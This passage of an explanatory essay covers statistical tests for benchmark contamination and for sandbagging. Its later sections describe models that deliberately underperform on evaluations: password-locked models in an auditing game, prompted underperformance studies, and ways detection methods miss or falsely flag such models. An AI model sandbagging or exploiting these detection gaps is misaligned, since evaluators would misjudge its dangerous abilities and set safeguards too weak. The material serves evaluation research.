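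The check failed for part of MMLU, a collection of 57 exam files. The test flagged 14 of the files for BioMedLM or for GPT-2, a model family older than MMLU. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least these 14 files are not exchangeable, so they dropped them and combined the p-values of the other 43. The combined p-value was 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They don't regard these numbers as proof, because the filter was a rule of thumb and the 43 tests are not independent.

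Creators of future benchmarks can easily make the symmetry hold by design if they shuffle the items before publication and say so. The test will still detect only a memory of the order, so it will miss questions that a developer scattered through the training data in a new order. A company that hides log-probabilities makes the test impossible to run.

### Why a low loss proves little

Other methods test whether the model has memorized the benchmark items. Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from the model's loss on that text, which is low when the model predicts it well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this evidence can't prove a commercial model was trained on a text, because nobody knows the test's false-positive rate.

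To estimate this rate directly, the accuser would have to sample from the null hypothesis, which means training many models *without* the text and counting how often the test flags them. She can't do this because she doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training method, and she couldn't afford to retrain a large model anyway.

Most researchers instead run their test on other texts that the model cannot have seen, and report how often it gives a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues use a "bad model" example to show why this can fail. Suppose chance events in training give half of the models trained without a text x a loss of 0 on it and the other half a loss of 1. On all other unseen texts, the loss is always 1. An accuser who treats any loss below 0.5 on x as proof of training will accuse an innocent developer half the time, but she will find no false alarms when she checks her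 method on the other unseen texts.

The substitute texts may also differ systematically from the disputed text. A common choice is text published after the model's training ended, but it mentions new events and covers different topics. The model may predict older text better for those reasons alone.

One could avoid this by comparing the published text with an unpublished alternative, such as an earlier draft. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included Leo Osborne, and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to passages about Harry Potter than to the same passages with the name Leo Osborne, because the training data would still contain reviews and encyclopedia articles about the books.

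This last objection matters a great deal in a copyright case, where the question is whether the developer copied the book. It matters less to an evaluator, because a model that learned a benchmark's answers from a discussion forum has the same unearned advantage as one that trained on the benchmark file. The evaluator can use the null hypothesis that the benchmark's publication had no effect on the model, and knowing that this is false is useful.

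### How badly the comparison with unseen texts can go wrong

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detection methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. The most successful method, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several membership scores for each text, then uses a t-test to compare the suspect texts with a validation set that the model never saw. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on Pythia models, whose training and held-out texts are closely matched. But when they used the test questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as the validation set, its results wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on those benchmarks' training questions. The likely reason is that the training and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

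A second method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, replaces the validation set with synthetic texts. The tester trains a small model on part of the suspect data and uses it to generate new continuations. With 2,000 texts per set, a typical benchmark size, a classifier given only the text could tell real from synthetic quite well, so the comparison mostly measured the quality of the imitation. Only 12 of 32 p-values led to the right conclusion, compared with 23 of 32 when the generator was trained on nearly all the available data.

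Missed detections were common too. LLM Dataset Inference did not detect training on the questions of MedQA-USMLE, a medical exam benchmark, in any of seven medical models. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google's Gemma 3 models probably did not train on the math benchmark GSM8K, because LLM Dataset Inference did not flag them and another method gave them low scores. This inference is weak because these methods often fail.

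*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) replaces the t-test with a conformal p-value, computed by ranking a suspected document's membership score among the scores of documents that the model has certainly not seen. The p-value is exact if a suspected document that the model was not trained on is exchangeable with these unseen documents. The paper also proves that if exchangeability holds only approximately, the false-positive rate at level *a* is at most *a* + δ, where δ is the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability under the true joint distribution of the scores and its probability under an exchangeable one.

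This bound quantifies the effect of a mismatch, but an auditor of a closed model cannot measure δ. It may be large even if each document differs only a little, since small differences can add up over the collection. In one case study, Niu and colleagues treat 105 classic books published by 2021 as the suspects and 60 books from 2023 as the unseen reference, so any difference between old and new books can look like a sign of training. δ is probably much smaller in another of their case studies, which uses scientific papers from the official training and held-out parts of The Pile, a public training dataset.

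*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) estimates what a model's score on an example would have been if the model had not trained on it. The method queries the existing model on similar examples instead of training new models. This improves detection considerably, but it assumes that the model's score changes smoothly from one example to its neighbors. The paper tests the method only on image classifiers. The assumption seems riskier for text, since changing one word in a question can change its answer.

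### Planting randomness before publication

All these methods try to find a fair comparison after the fact, whereas Zhang and colleagues recommend creating one in advance. The owner of some data draws a string x at random from a set 𝒳 of candidates and publishes x with the data. Later she computes the model's loss on every candidate and ranks them from lowest loss (rank 1) to highest, giving tied candidates the worst of the ranks they occupy. She concludes that the model was trained on x if x has rank k or better.

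If x had no influence on the model, her false-positive rate is at most k/|𝒳|, where |𝒳| is the number of candidates. For any fixed model, the losses on the candidates are fixed numbers, and at most k candidates can have rank k or better. Since she drew x uniformly and independently of the model, the probability that x is one of them is at most k/|𝒳|. This bound holds for every model that training might have produced, so it also holds on average over them. Fisher's tea test works the same way, with the lady's fixed preferences in place of the model's losses.

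The bound holds for the "bad model" too. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, one of which has a loss of 0 half the time for no good reason, and the owner accuses only at rank 1. She makes a false accusation only if she drew that candidate and its loss is 0, which has a probability of 1 in 2,000, below the bound of 1 in 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit identifier, such as 456-844-200, to each article. If the real identifier has the lowest loss of the billion possible ones, the p-value is one in a billion. For a false-positive rate of 1%, it only has to be among the ten million with the lowest loss. Instead of computing a billion losses, the site can draw 999 other identifiers at random and use the formula (1 + b)/1,000. Since nobody is likely to discuss a meaningless number, publishing it should hardly affect other texts.

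Such a planted string is called a canary. Privacy researchers often report a canary's *exposure* instead of a p-value. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) gives exposure as log₂(n) − log₂(rank), where the rank is the canary's place among n similar strings that the researcher withheld. The p-value is therefore roughly 2^(−exposure). A model that has memorized nothing gives a median exposure of 1, which corresponds to p = 0.5. A single canary is significant at the 5% level if its exposure is at least about 4.3.

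A canary only proves that its own text reached the training data. A developer can delete the canary and keep the questions next to it. Watermarking avoids this by putting the random choice into the wording of the questions. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), a benchmark's owner has a model rephrase each document several times. Each version carries a watermark, a slight statistical bias in word choice that depends on a random key. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. A model trained on the published versions should predict them better than the private ones.

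*STAMP* tests for training on a benchmark with a paired t-test after trimming the most extreme differences, so its p-values are approximate. They would be exact if the benchmark's owner chose which of four versions of each document to publish uniformly at random, separately for each document, and counted how often the model predicted the published version best. For a document the model never saw, the probability of this is at most 1/4.

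*Perturb Your Data* (2025) describes a related watermark and reports no false positives on a model that had not seen the watermarked data. But its threshold is p < 0.0001, and a few runs without a false positive can't confirm an error rate of one in ten thousand, so the justification for that rate has to come from the randomization.

### Detecting contamination from answers alone

Losses and log-probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so Cheng and colleagues designed DyePack to use only the model's answers. Before releasing a multiple-choice benchmark, its creators add items that contain odd phrases, such as an instruction to trust one's intuition. For each phrase, they draw one answer option at random and mark it as correct in every item with that phrase, regardless of the true answer. A model that trains on the file learns to give that option whenever the phrase appears.

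To test a model, the creators find its most frequent answer for each phrase and count how many of these match the options they drew. A model that never saw the file may have strong habits, such as answering A when unsure, but its habits are independent of the draw. With K options, each phrase produces a match with probability 1/K. The number of matches among B phrases therefore follows a binomial distribution exactly:

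P(at least t matches) = Σ from i = t to B of C(B, i) (1/K)^i (1 − 1/K)^(B−i),

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. One phrase with ten options would lead to a false accusation 10% of the time. With eight phrases, the probability of at least seven matches is 0.000073%.

Cheng and colleagues trained five models on such files for one pass. With eight phrases in MMLU-Pro, four of the models matched on all eight and the fifth on seven. Before this training, none of the five had matched on more than one. The false-positive rate is reliable as long as the draw was random, but the test loses power if the developer finds the odd phrases and deletes those items. The method also doesn't work for benchmarks that are already public.

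### What a negative result is worth

A non-significant result may mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test is weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how the power of a test depends on three quantities. The first is the number of items. The second is the fraction f of the benchmark that the model saw. The third, which they call efficacy (e), is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. For 80% power at the 5% level, a test of the average score needs about

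(2.486 / (f × e))² items.

Halving the fraction that the model saw therefore quadruples the number of items required.

How well the test works depends on the form in which the items appeared in the training data. Shihab and colleagues continued training a small Pythia model (160 million parameters) on general text, adding four copies each of 200 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They measured the gap between the model's loss on these items and its loss on 200 others, subtracted the same gap in a model trained without the items, and repeated this for five training runs. The last column below applies their formula to the gaps they measured, assuming the model was trained on a tenth of the benchmark.

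| What the model saw | Gap, in standard deviations | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | about 600 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | about 1,300 |
| Same words in shuffled order | 0.44 | about 3,200 |
| Answer or rationale only | −0.01 | no number suffices |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a test like this could barely detect that a model had seen paraphrases of a tenth of them. Even these numbers overstate what the test can detect, because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation. When Shihab and colleagues checked the budgets it gave in nine settings, the power fell short of 80% in all nine. They got better results by simulating the actual permutation test on calibration data, but this requires examples that the model is known to have seen and others that it is known not to have seen. Outsiders usually lack these for a closed model.

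The last row of the table is the most troubling for evaluators, because knowing the answers inflates a benchmark score. The experiment shows only that this score detected no trace of such training after four copies in a small model, not that it leaves none in general.

Reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, causes similar trouble. The developer rewards the model for successful answers rather than training it to reproduce a given text, so a problem the model has practiced many times may not have a low loss. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that likelihood-based methods that work for earlier stages become unreliable here. It instead measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examine the model's internal layers and find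 that contamination makes the representations more rigid and more sensitive to small changes in the input. Their method outperforms detectors that use only the outputs, but it requires access to the model's internals. Success on models whose training data is known also doesn't establish a false-positive rate for a model whose training data is unknown.

For a new benchmark, a simple design works at every stage of training. The creators write 1,000 questions, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. If publication had no effect on the model, the two halves are exchangeable, and a permutation test is exact for any statistic, including plain accuracy. If a model answers 80% of the published questions and 70% of the secret ones correctly, the one-sided p-value is about 0.0002. The test needs no log-probabilities, and it can detect training on paraphrases or leaked answers, or practice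 through reinforcement learning, provided they raised the score. The difference in accuracy between the two halves directly estimates the size of that increase.

This test also has low power. With scores of 80% against 78%, the p-value would be about 0.24. The secret half also doesn't stay secret for long if the evaluator has to send it to the developer's servers each time she tests a model.

### Extraction, and the end of SWE-bench Verified

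Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of proof that a model was trained on data that is already public, which is that the model can be made to reproduce a long passage word for word. They estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, assuming the continuations are about equally likely. Nobody can count the plausible continuations, but several sentences of distinctive prose have so many that the exact number hardly matters. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", however, is no evidence of training, because few other continuations are plausible.

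Benchmark questions are often closer to the second case. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) studies tests that give a model the beginning of a math problem and check whether it can complete the rest. When the model sees the first 80% of the text, 8.6% of its completions match exactly even on problems it cannot have seen. The paper recommends showing at most 60% of the text and leaving at least 15 words to complete. It also finds almost no recall in models fine-tuned from ones that these tests heavily flag, so a failure to reproduce the text is only weak evidence that a model was not trained on the benchmark.

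The best-known contamination finding of 2026, on SWE-bench Verified, came from extraction, not a significance test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a bug report from a public software project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. The order test would have been little use here, because models can learn the bug fixes from the projects' own pages without seeing the benchmark file.

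OpenAI first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct fix and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced fixes or details of task descriptions for some tasks.

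This procedure has no known false-positive rate. Fifteen adaptive turns is a lot of prompting, and some of the published examples are less conclusive than they look. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, but the fix deleted that comment, so it was already in the project's public code and the model could have known it without seeing the fix or the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the right correction to a pattern for valid usernames, which changes only a couple of characters, but it also gave the exact line numbers, which are much harder to guess.

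Even so, the evidence was probably enough for OpenAI's decision, because wrongly retiring a benchmark does far less harm than wrongly accusing a developer of cheating. OpenAI had also reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and the serious flaws it found in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them were a second reason to retire the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken and withdrew its recommendation. These tasks had faults that a contamination test would not have found. Some tests rejected correct solutions, others accepted incomplete ones, and some descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behavior.

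## Can a test show that a model is underperforming on purpose?

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation despite having the capability being tested. It makes the model's score too low, the opposite of the error caused by training on the benchmark. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be, so if a model sandbags on these tests, they might release it with safeguards that are too weak.

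A low score is no evidence of sandbagging, because weak models get low scores too. To use a significance test, an evaluator needs a null hypothesis that an honest model would satisfy and a sandbagging model might not. Researchers have tried three:

- The model's answers ignore which option is correct.
- The model behaves like honest models.
- The model scores equally well under two conditions, for example with and without a hint that the test measures dangerous abilities.

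An evaluator can't use shuffling or ranking to test the hypothesis that a model does not intend to underperform, because that hypothesis implies no symmetry among the model's answers. She can only reject one of the three hypotheses above and then argue that the best explanation is that the model underperformed on purpose.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists have the same problem with people who feign memory loss, deafness or low intelligence. One solution is to ask a series of questions, each with two possible answers. People who don't know the answers have to guess, and they get about half right. Someone who gets far fewer right is probably recognizing the right answers and avoiding them.

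*Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a Japanese theft suspect who answered "I do not know" to almost everything, including single-digit sums. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set in all of more than ten trials. A guesser gets ten out of ten wrong with probability 1/1,024. Another suspect got only 5 out of 22 right, which has a p-value of 0.8%.

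*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in laboratory studies, the test clears about 95% of people who really have a deficit but catches only 40% to 60% of those who feign one. A score near chance is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

AI benchmarks often have more than two options per question, which lowers the chance score and makes it harder to show that a model scored below it. With two options, five wrong answers in a row are significant at the 5% level, but with ten options, where a guesser gets 10% right on average, it takes 29. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) uses the binomial distribution to calculate such limits for hearing tests with 2 to 10 options.

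A language model that doesn't know the answer may not guess evenly, since many models favor certain letters. The evaluator can get an exact test anyway if she randomizes the positions of the options, as Fisher randomized the cups. Number the positions 0 to 9 and say that the correct option is at position c in the benchmark file. For each question, the evaluator draws a number R from 0 to 9, all equally probable, and moves every option R places along, with the last ones wrapping around to the start. The correct option is now at position (c + R) mod 10. If the position A that the model chooses does not depend on R, then

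P(A is correct) = Σ from a = 0 to 9 of P(A = a) × P((c + R) mod 10 = a) = Σ P(A = a) × 1/10 = 1/10.

So any rule that ignores the content of the options, such as always answering E or picking a letter based on the wording of the question, scores exactly 10% in expectation. If the evaluator draws a new R for each question, the number of correct answers under such a rule follows a binomial distribution exactly. With 500 questions, 38 or fewer correct answers are significantly below chance at the 5% level.

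### Honest models that score below chance

A significant result shows that the model's choices depended on the content of the options and that the model tended to avoid the correct one. The model may have known the correct answers, or the wrong options may have misled it.

Tsuji's coin test illustrates the difference. In the first trial, the suspect preferred two 10-yen coins and a 50-yen coin to a single 100-yen coin. In the second, he preferred three 10-yen coins to a 50-yen coin and a 1-yen coin. Someone who honestly believed that more coins are worth more would have made the same two mistakes. Tsuji varied which set had more coins in the other trials, so this belief can't explain wrong answers in every trial.

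A few misleading options can be enough to produce a significant result. Suppose a model knows none of the answers to 500 questions with ten options each. On half of the questions, it picks a plausible wrong option 80% of the time and guesses among all ten options the rest of the time. On the other half, it always guesses. It gets 2% of the first half right and 10% of the second, for an average of 6%. Thirty correct answers out of 500 have a p-value of 0.1%, even though the model did its best.

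*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. In the multiple-choice version, most models scored below chance, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues had removed questions that their target model, GPT-3, consistently got right, which automatically lowers GPT-3's score. But the larger GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which weren't used in the filtering, also did worse than the smaller ones. When they changed one to three words per question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The best explanation is that the larger models had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly.

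Models have since improved. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) reported that the most capable models now often scored highest on the benchmark. But an evaluator who tests a new model on unfamiliar questions can't assume that it has no such misconceptions.

Neutral wrong options are also hard to write. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal questions by showing them only the answer options. In one attempt to make the options uninformative, the researchers replaced the wrong ones with true statements of law, taken from the correct answers to other questions. They found no rule for choosing the replacements that brought accuracy to chance. Rotating the options doesn't help, because a model that is biased against the wording of the correct option will avoid it in any position.

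Tsuji recommends questions that anyone of normal intelligence would find easy. For a language model, this means questions that comparable honest models nearly always answer correctly. Tests of dangerous abilities usually need hard questions with plausible wrong options, so a below-chance score is more ambiguous on these tests.

### What small models did when told to underperform

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) describes a pilot of the below-chance test on language models. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered ten-option MMLU-Pro questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered 500 questions per field under each of four types of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. One instruction told the models to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model.

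Cacioli ran an exact binomial test for each of the 12 combinations of model and field, at a strict level that allowed for the number of tests. A combination needed 29 or fewer correct answers out of 500 to count as below chance. None of the 12 came close, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%. The results for economics are typical, except that the last column shows an extra instruction, to pick the option least likely to be correct:

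| Model | Honest | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama followed it, but by shifting toward the middle answer letters rather than avoiding the correct answers, and 58% of its answers were E or F. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, Llama's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher than it was without the instruction.

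The last column shows that Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when told exactly what to do. Each model was given this instruction on only about 167 questions per field, so 2.4% means about four correct answers, with a p-value of roughly 0.00014. By the same calculation, four of the eight results for Qwen and Phi would pass Cacioli's strict threshold. The below-chance test therefore had enough power to detect models that avoid correct answers, but the models did not avoid them when asked only in general terms to underperform.

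Cacioli kept the options in their published order, so the chance level of 10% was only approximate. A model that always answers E scores the share of questions whose answer is E, which may not be exactly 10%. The fixed order also makes it unclear whether Llama picked certain letters because of the letters themselves or because of the options listed under them.

The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), therefore rotated the options of the same 2,000 questions by one to nine places. It used normalized entropy to measure how evenly a model spreads its answers over the ten letters. The entropy is 1 if the model gives every letter equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one. Instructing Llama to underperform lowered its entropy from 0.972 to 0.681 and its accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7%.

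Cacioli had decided in advance to conclude that Llama was following positions only if it kept the same letter after rotation on more than half of the questions and met two other conditions. It kept the same letter on 37.3%, so the planned test was inconclusive. But the overall distribution of letters hardly changed, with Llama answering E 51.2% of the time before rotation and 49.9% after it. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. These supporting results make a preference for positions very plausible.

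(The rotation never left the options in place, so its chance level wasn't exactly 10% either. If a share s of the questions had E as the original answer, a model that always says E would score (1 − s)/9. That is 10% when s is 10%, but 9.3% when s is 16%. Including a rotation of zero places would have fixed this.)

An evaluator could treat a drop in entropy as a warning sign, but Cacioli notes that its false-positive rate is unknown. Other stressful or confusing instructions might cause the same drop. The size of the effect also varied. Llama's entropy under the instruction to underperform was 0.793 in the pilot and 0.681 in the follow-up, on the same questions.

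In a third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), Cacioli told Llama-3-8B to work out the correct answer and then avoid it. The model put 99.9% of its answers on the letter I and scored 9.9%. The instructions made it underperform, but its answers were almost independent of which option was correct, so the below-chance test correctly did not reject its null hypothesis. These models are far smaller than current frontier models, which may well follow such an instruction better.

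### Comparing a suspect with honest models

To find the false-positive rate for low entropy, or for any other suspicious sign, an evaluator needs honest models for comparison. She chooses a suspicion score, computes it for n models known to be honest, and ranks the suspect among them. This gives a conformal p-value, which is valid if an honest suspect would be exchangeable with the reference models. The p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 reference models, and a test at the 1% level needs at least 99. To limit the chance of any false accusation among five suspects to 5%, she could test each at the 1% level, using 99 reference models. Asking each model more questions makes the scores more precise but doesn't lower the minimum p-value, which depends only on the number of reference models. As in the split procedure, honest models used to develop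 the score can't also serve as reference models.

Even with exactly 19 suitable reference models, the 5% error rate is an average over the sets of models the evaluator might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that the rate can be too high for people with an unlucky calibration set, which here means the reference models. Suppose the models are independent draws from one population, without ties, and the evaluator flags any suspect that scores higher than all 19. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that her set would lead her to flag more than 10% of honest models. If she uses the same set for every suspect, the higher error rate applies to all of them.

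Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. The suspected model must be like another draw from the same population as the reference models, but it is usually newer and more capable than the models people have had time to check. Honest models also differ a lot from one another. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, such as whether they were trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. Llama-3.3-70B falsely answered yes to 3 of them and Llama-3.1-8B to 6, while other ordinary models answered yes to none. If all the reference models came from a family that answers no, an honest Llama model would appear to be sandbagging.

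*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) has a much larger reference group of 171 genuine models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how a test-taker at a given overall level should do on each question. A "person-fit" statistic then measures how well the actual pattern of responses matches those estimates. The paper computes this statistic for responses to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and flags a run if it falls below −0.87, as it does for 10% of the genuine models. In theory the statistic roughly follows a standard normal curve, which would put 19% of them below that value, so it is worth ranking runs against genuine models instead of relying on the curve.

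The test flagged 29 of 30 runs with one kind of instructed underperformance, but only 11 of 31 runs with another. The 10% false-positive rate applies to new models that resemble the 171 models. If many of the 171 are variants of the same few base models, they provide less information than 171 independent models would.

### An auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well people can find sandbagging models. The study came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were benign, but two had odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to cause false alarms. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

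The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It identified Oak but missed Cedar, flagged all three benign models, and recommended deploying only Cedar. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then classified Cedar and the benign Maple correctly, but no longer flagged Oak. In both phases it classified fewer models correctly than if it had declared all five honest, which would have been right for three.

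The rules allowed the blue team only one trusted reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, and forbade comparisons among the five suspects. With a single reference model, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/2, so no conformal test comparing a suspect with the reference could have been significant. The blue team had to judge for itself how large a difference was suspicious.

The model called Yew shows how badly that can go. Yew was a copy of the reference model itself, with extra layers that changed nothing except its apparent size. The blue team expected such a large model to do better and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. (Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its probabilities somewhat, because the rules required high ones to win.)

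The choice of reference data also mattered when the blue team examined the models' internal activations. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in those activations. The probes correctly identified Cedar. They also gave Maple higher deception scores on the tests than on a small set of ordinary conversations, which made it look suspicious. That difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison after the game with a larger and more varied set of conversations.

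If three benign models are drawn independently, a method with a 5% false-positive rate has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of flagging all three. The blue team's methods clearly had a much higher false-positive rate on these models. But the red team had designed the models to be confusing, so the result doesn't show how often the same methods would flag an ordinary honest model. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team had flagged none of the three benign ones. Taylor and colleagues offer "no quantitative guarantees" because they had only ten models and one blue team.

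The game also provides little evidence about intent. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform under certain conditions, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this may produce a reflex in models that don't understand its purpose. Even a perfect blue team would have found the conditional underperformance without learning whether it was purposeful.

### Comparing a model with itself

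An evaluator without enough reference models can compare the suspected model with itself. She asks it the same questions under two conditions and tests the hypothesis that the condition makes no difference. For answers scored right or wrong, the usual test is McNemar's, which uses only the questions where the two results differ.

Taylor and colleagues used this test to check the red team's work. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, and the difference had to be significant at the 5% level with 100 questions. A 10-point difference is not always significant. If the model gets 13 questions right only with the password and 3 only without it, the exact two-sided p-value is 2.1%. If the numbers are 20 and 10, the difference is still 10 points, but the p-value is 9.9%.

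A paired test can detect underperformance even when the model's score stays far above chance. In Cacioli's follow-up, Llama's drop from 38.0% to 21.7% was significant on McNemar's test (p < 0.001). But Cacioli had written the instruction that caused the drop, just as the red team knew the password. An evaluator who doesn't know what makes a suspect model underperform has to find two conditions under which it behaves differently.

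One approach is to vary whether the model thinks it is taking a dangerous-capability test. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives models a goal and tells them that a high score on such a test would lead to changes that stop them from pursuing it. It then compares their answers to ordinary questions with their answers to questions that contain a sign of the test. It also trains the models on invented documents about how they are overseen. According to the paper, this can reveal a propensity to sandbag, but not that a model is sandbagging on a particular evaluation. The method also depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested or its tendency to act on that belief.

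Choosing questions based on the model's own answers can create a false drop in its score. *Propensities Please* uses only questions that the same model got right in the plain condition, which makes sense because a model can't hide knowledge it doesn't have. But suppose a model's answers vary from run to run, and it gets each question right 80% of the time with or without the sign. On the selected questions, its plain score is 100% by construction, and its score with the sign will be about 80%. McNemar's test would find a significant drop that the sign did not cause. To avoid this, the evaluator can use the plain answers only to select questions, then ask those questions again in both conditions.

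Even a real difference between the conditions may not come from deliberate underperformance, because almost any change to a prompt can affect a model's score. The blue team tried standard methods for improving performance along with 16 other prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped an honest model. Many of these raised the scores of benign models as much as those of sandbagging ones, or more. With enough questions, an evaluator will therefore often reject the hypothesis that a prompt has no effect, even for an honest model. She learns more by comparing the suspicious sign with an irrelevant sign of similar length, provided she chooses at random which questions get which sign.

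### Why training helps honest models too

Training was the blue team's most effective tool. For each test, the team trained the suspect on a single correct solution from a stronger model, then measured its score again. Cedar improved a lot on every test where it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but in a later experiment the training raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so most of the improvement from training did not come from undoing the sandbagging.

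Benign models improved as well. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. A correct example can show a model which format to use or how to approach a problem, and an honest model may not have been doing its best before seeing one. The largest gains came in tic-tac-toe, where most models reached almost 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model only had to repeat the winning moves from the example.

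The blue team trained each model for many rounds and kept the version with the highest score on the evaluation, which can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose training does nothing and the model gets each of 100 questions right with probability 1/2 on every attempt. Its score will typically vary by about 5 points between runs, and the best of ten runs will be about 8 points above the average. An ordinary paired test does not correct for this selection. The evaluator can avoid the problem by picking the version on one set of questions and testing it on another.

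Another way to look for hidden ability is to add random noise to a model's weights, which may disrupt the sandbagging more than the ability itself. Taylor and colleagues divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference between the averages was significant (p = 0.018), but the results for individual tasks were too inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

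To find out whether a suspect model's improvement is unusually large, the evaluator would have to give many honest models the same training and rank the suspect's gain among theirs. She would again need at least 19 honest models for a test at the 5% level.

The evaluator may not need to know why the score rose after training, however. If a developer wants to know whether a model can help with an attack, the higher score is more relevant than the original one, whether the model was sandbagging or merely needed an example. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, but they caution that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than the password-based kind. The training is less useful for finding out whether models have started to deceive their evaluators.

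### Making sandbagging the null hypothesis

All of the tests so far presume that the model is honest. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) instead use the null hypothesis that the model is sandbagging, with the alternative that it is incompetent, so a false positive clears a sandbagging model.

"The model is sandbagging" is too vague to use in calculating a probability, so Dyer and colleagues build a mathematical model of one kind of sandbagging agent. The agent performs up to 50 tasks and gets a danger score for each. It prefers dangerous actions, but the evaluators shut it down if its total score reaches a limit. If it stays below the limit, it can act freely for a number of steps afterwards. Dyer and colleagues work out the agent's best strategy, which is often to choose less dangerous actions than it would prefer. They also model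 an incompetent agent, which always takes the least dangerous action.

For an observed series of scores r, let f₀(r) be its probability under the sandbagging strategy and f₁(r) its probability under incompetence. The evaluator clears the model if

f₁(r)/f₀(r) > b,

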